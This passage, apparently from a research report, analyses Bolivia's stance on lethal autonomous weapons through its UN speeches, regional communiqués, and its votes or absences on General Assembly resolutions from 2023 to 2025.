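Costa Rica hosted a conference of Latin American and Caribbean governments at Belén in February 2023. The conference's Belén Communiqué called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, the formula the Non-Aligned Movement had used in 2018. In March the Ibero-American summit in Santo Domingo issued a special communiqué with a similar aim. Bolivia shares responsibility for the Santo Domingo communiqué because it is one of the 22 members of the Ibero-American Conference, which adopts its summit texts by consensus. The Belén Communiqué is weaker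 evidence of Bolivia's position, because a government in the region did not necessarily attend the conference or agree to the text.

Bolivia also appears in the annex to the Secretary-General's 2024 report on autonomous weapons, in what looks like a joint reply by Ibero-American states. A joint reply would still be a group position, but it would be better evidence of Bolivia's own view than a paper in the name of some 120 non-aligned states, since a government presumably has to agree before others list it by name.

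### The First Committee speech of October 2023

On 4 October 2023 Bolivia's ambassador to the United Nations, Diego Pary Rodríguez, spoke in the First Committee's general debate. The text of his speech, *Intervención del Estado Plurinacional de Bolivia ante las Naciones Unidas* (2023), from Bolivia's Permanent Mission to the UN, does not mention autonomous weapons.

Nuclear weapons were the largest topic of the speech. Pary called their complete elimination an imperative for peace, rejected nuclear testing, and urged states to join the treaty that bans them. He then discussed chemical and biological weapons, the safe management of ammunition, the illicit trade in small arms, cyberspace and outer space. He hoped for a mechanism or a legally binding agreement to keep the use of outer space strictly peaceful. Bolivia was therefore willing to ask for new law on a developing military technology,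 but it did not ask for any on autonomous weapons in this speech.

The omission suggests that autonomous weapons were not among Bolivia's main disarmament concerns that autumn, just before the Assembly first voted on them. It is not evidence that Bolivia had changed its mind, because the speech was limited to eight minutes and the committee holds separate thematic debates where delegations can discuss particular weapons.

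Introducing Bolivia's position on nuclear weapons, Pary also said that the country's constitution declares it a firm promoter of peace with social justice. The government therefore connects the constitution with disarmament, but his statement does not show that the constitution motivated the 2015 call for a ban.

Pary began the speech by endorsing two statements, one by Indonesia for the Non-Aligned Movement and one by Saint Vincent and the Grenadines for the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States. If either statement included a passage on autonomous weapons, Bolivia endorsed that too.

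### Three resolutions

The Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, was mainly a request for information. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), the draft stressed the "urgent need" to address the concerns these weapons raise and asked the Secretary-General to collect and report on states' views. It also asked him to invite views from the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. The committee approved the draft by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, after voting separately on 11 of its provisions.

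The second resolution, 79/62, led to open informal consultations in 2025. In the third, 80/57, the Assembly asked the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument that the expert group was drafting in Geneva.

| Resolution | Date of Assembly vote | Yes–no–abstain | Main result or request | Bolivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | 22 December 2023 | 152–4–11 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | Yes |
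| 79/62 | 2 December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Open informal consultations in 2025 | Yes |
| 80/57 | 1 December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Completion of the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" | Neither against nor abstaining; very probably did not vote |

The UN General Assembly's voting records, both titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023 and 2024), show Bolivia's two yes votes.

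None of the three resolutions bans a weapon or opens negotiations on a treaty. The third, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), is the most specific about a future instrument, but it is still far from what Bolivia asked for in 2015. In it, the Assembly notes the Secretary-General's call for negotiations on a binding two-tier treaty but does not make that call itself. Its request to the CCW's parties concerns "an instrument" and does not say that this should be legally binding.

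The resolution also touches on both of Bolivia's 2015 arguments without accepting either. Bolivia had said that the right to life should not be delegated to a machine. The Assembly stresses "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force", citing responsibility, accountability and compliance with the law. A government that thinks human programming and testing are enough could agree with that wording.

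Bolivia had also doubted that humanitarian and human rights law were sufficient. The Assembly affirms that both apply to autonomous weapons, and that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Neither statement settles whether the existing rules are enough. The preamble also says that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances", which resembles the argument Israel and Canada made against a ban in 2015.

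### What the yes votes show

Because the resolutions called for so little, governments that opposed a ban could vote for them. The United States, which was still calling treaty negotiations premature in 2019, voted yes in both 2023 and 2024. So did the United Kingdom, which had argued when Bolivia spoke in 2015 that existing law was sufficient. Bolivia's yes votes are good evidence that it wanted the United Nations to keep working on the subject, but not that it still wanted a ban.

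The votes were also easy to cast, since few states opposed the resolutions. In 2023 only Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia did, as the United Nations reported at the time. Every South American state voted yes both times except Venezuela, which has no recorded vote in either year.

Bolivia's votes are better compared with those of the other governments on the campaign's list. Of the 30 states listed as supporters of a ban in October 2019, 28 are UN members and can vote in the Assembly. In 2023, 26 of them, including Bolivia, voted yes, while China abstained and Venezuela did not vote. In 2024, the number of yes votes, again including Bolivia's, fell to 25 because Nicaragua also abstained.

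### The missed vote of 6 November 2025

The third resolution came before the First Committee on 6 November 2025 as draft L.41. Austria, Brazil and nine other states were its main sponsors. The committee adopted it by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, approving a resolution on the subject for the third year in a row (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025).

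Bolivia did not vote on the draft. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) names every state that voted for it, voted against it or abstained, and Bolivia is not among them. Bolivia is also missing from the 11 votes on individual paragraphs and from the list of sponsors.

This set Bolivia apart from the other early supporters of a ban. Seven of the nine states on the campaign's March 2016 list are UN members, and the six besides Bolivia (Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, Pakistan and Zimbabwe) all voted for L.41. Of the 28 UN members on the longer 2019 list, 23 voted yes, Argentina, China and Nicaragua abstained, and Bolivia and Venezuela did not vote.

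Bolivia's voting record that week suggests that it missed the vote because its delegates were elsewhere, rather than to avoid taking a side. On the same day, the committee voted on L.46, a resolution on artificial intelligence in the military domain drafted by the Netherlands and South Korea. Bolivia was one of its sponsors, yet has no recorded vote on it. Bolivia also did not vote on the report of the UN Disarmament Commission, which passed that day by 168 votes to 1. It had little reason to avoid voting on a resolution it was sponsoring, and not much more reason to avoid voting on a report that only one state opposed.

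Bolivia was still openly opposing the United States two days before it missed the vote on autonomous weapons, so fear of offending Washington, which voted against L.41 and L.46, does not explain the pattern well. On 31 October Bolivia voted for a resolution on the nuclear test ban treaty that it had sponsored and only the United States opposed. On 4 November it voted for a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space that only Israel and the United States voted against.

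Bolivia may have missed some earlier votes deliberately. On 31 October it voted for the full text of a Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament but has no recorded vote on several of its paragraphs at the same meeting. On 6 November, however, it missed the votes on the complete drafts as well as those on their paragraphs, which looks more like an absence than a dispute over wording.

Missing the vote was not unusual. Twenty-four UN members have no recorded vote on L.41 as a whole, including Venezuela, Tonga and Cabo Verde, which all sponsored it. The rapporteur told the Assembly that the committee had finished a day early that year and held five fewer meetings than planned, while delegations had requested 160 votes on proposals or parts of them. A small mission could easily miss some of these votes, but Bolivia has given no known explanation for not voting.

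Delegations can correct the record after a vote. The United Nations list, published on 18 November, includes notes that Cabo Verde had intended to vote for the test ban resolution and that Estonia had intended to support a paragraph on nuclear disarmament. It has no such note from Bolivia about L.41. Bolivia may have seen no need for one, since one more yes vote would not have changed the result.

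The separate votes on individual paragraphs would have been a better guide to Bolivia's current view than the vote on the whole text. The committee voted 135 to 3, with 14 abstentions, to approve the paragraph noting the Secretary-General's call for a treaty. Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it, and Japan and South Korea abstained, although both voted for the complete resolution. A yes vote from Bolivia on this paragraph would have been some evidence that it was comfortable with the two-tier approach.

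Bolivia's sponsorship of L.46 shows that its delegation had not lost all interest in military technology. But that resolution is even less of a substitute for a ban. Its practical result was a decision to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on artificial intelligence in the military domain, and France, Germany and the United Kingdom also sponsored it.

### The change of government and the Assembly vote

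Rodrigo Paz became president of Bolivia on 8 November 2025, succeeding Luis Arce. His inauguration ended almost twenty years of government by the Movement for Socialism, interrupted for one year. Bolivia called for a ban in 2015 and voted yes in 2023 and 2024 under that party's governments.

Paz took office two days after the First Committee voted on L.41, so if Bolivia missed that vote deliberately, the decision was not his government's. He had won the election in October, and the outgoing administration may have been distracted or reluctant to issue instructions. However, Bolivia's delegation continued to vote on other disarmament resolutions after the election.

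On 1 December, just over three weeks into Paz's presidency, the full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/57 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained.

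Bolivia was therefore either one of the 164 states that voted for the resolution or one of the 16 members that did not vote. An unofficial list of the states in favour omits Bolivia, so it very likely missed this vote as well.

A second absence, this time under the new government, is still weak evidence of a new policy. A government that wanted to distance itself from the resolution could have abstained, as Argentina did after voting yes in 2023 and 2024. Argentina's shift is also a reason not to read too much into a change of president, because both the yes votes and the abstention came under Javier Milei, who took office before the 2023 vote.

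The other votes of 1 December also show no sign of a reversal. Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, and Paraguay abstained. Bolivia, which had supported that text in committee, did neither. The United Nations press release does not list Bolivia as opposing or abstaining on any resolution. Bolivia could have voted yes throughout or missed the meeting, so this is evidence against a turn to open opposition but does not establish continued support.

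### The decisions due in 2026

In resolution 80/57 the Assembly put autonomous weapons on the provisional agenda of its next session, which began in September 2026. The CCW's parties were due to consider the expert group's work at their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva that November. Bolivia could support another resolution simply by voting in New York, where it has a permanent mission, but in Geneva it would have to send or assign someone to follow the details of a draft, which it had repeatedly not done between 2016 and 2022.

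The Assembly had acknowledged this problem in the preamble to 80/57, which stressed the importance of supporting developing countries' "effective, equitable and meaningful participation" in forums on autonomous weapons. That wording does not create a fund or pay for delegates. Another yes vote in New York would also not be enough to show what Bolivia wants from a treaty, since a government can support a resolution like 80/57 whether it favours a complete ban, the two-tier approach or no treaty at all.
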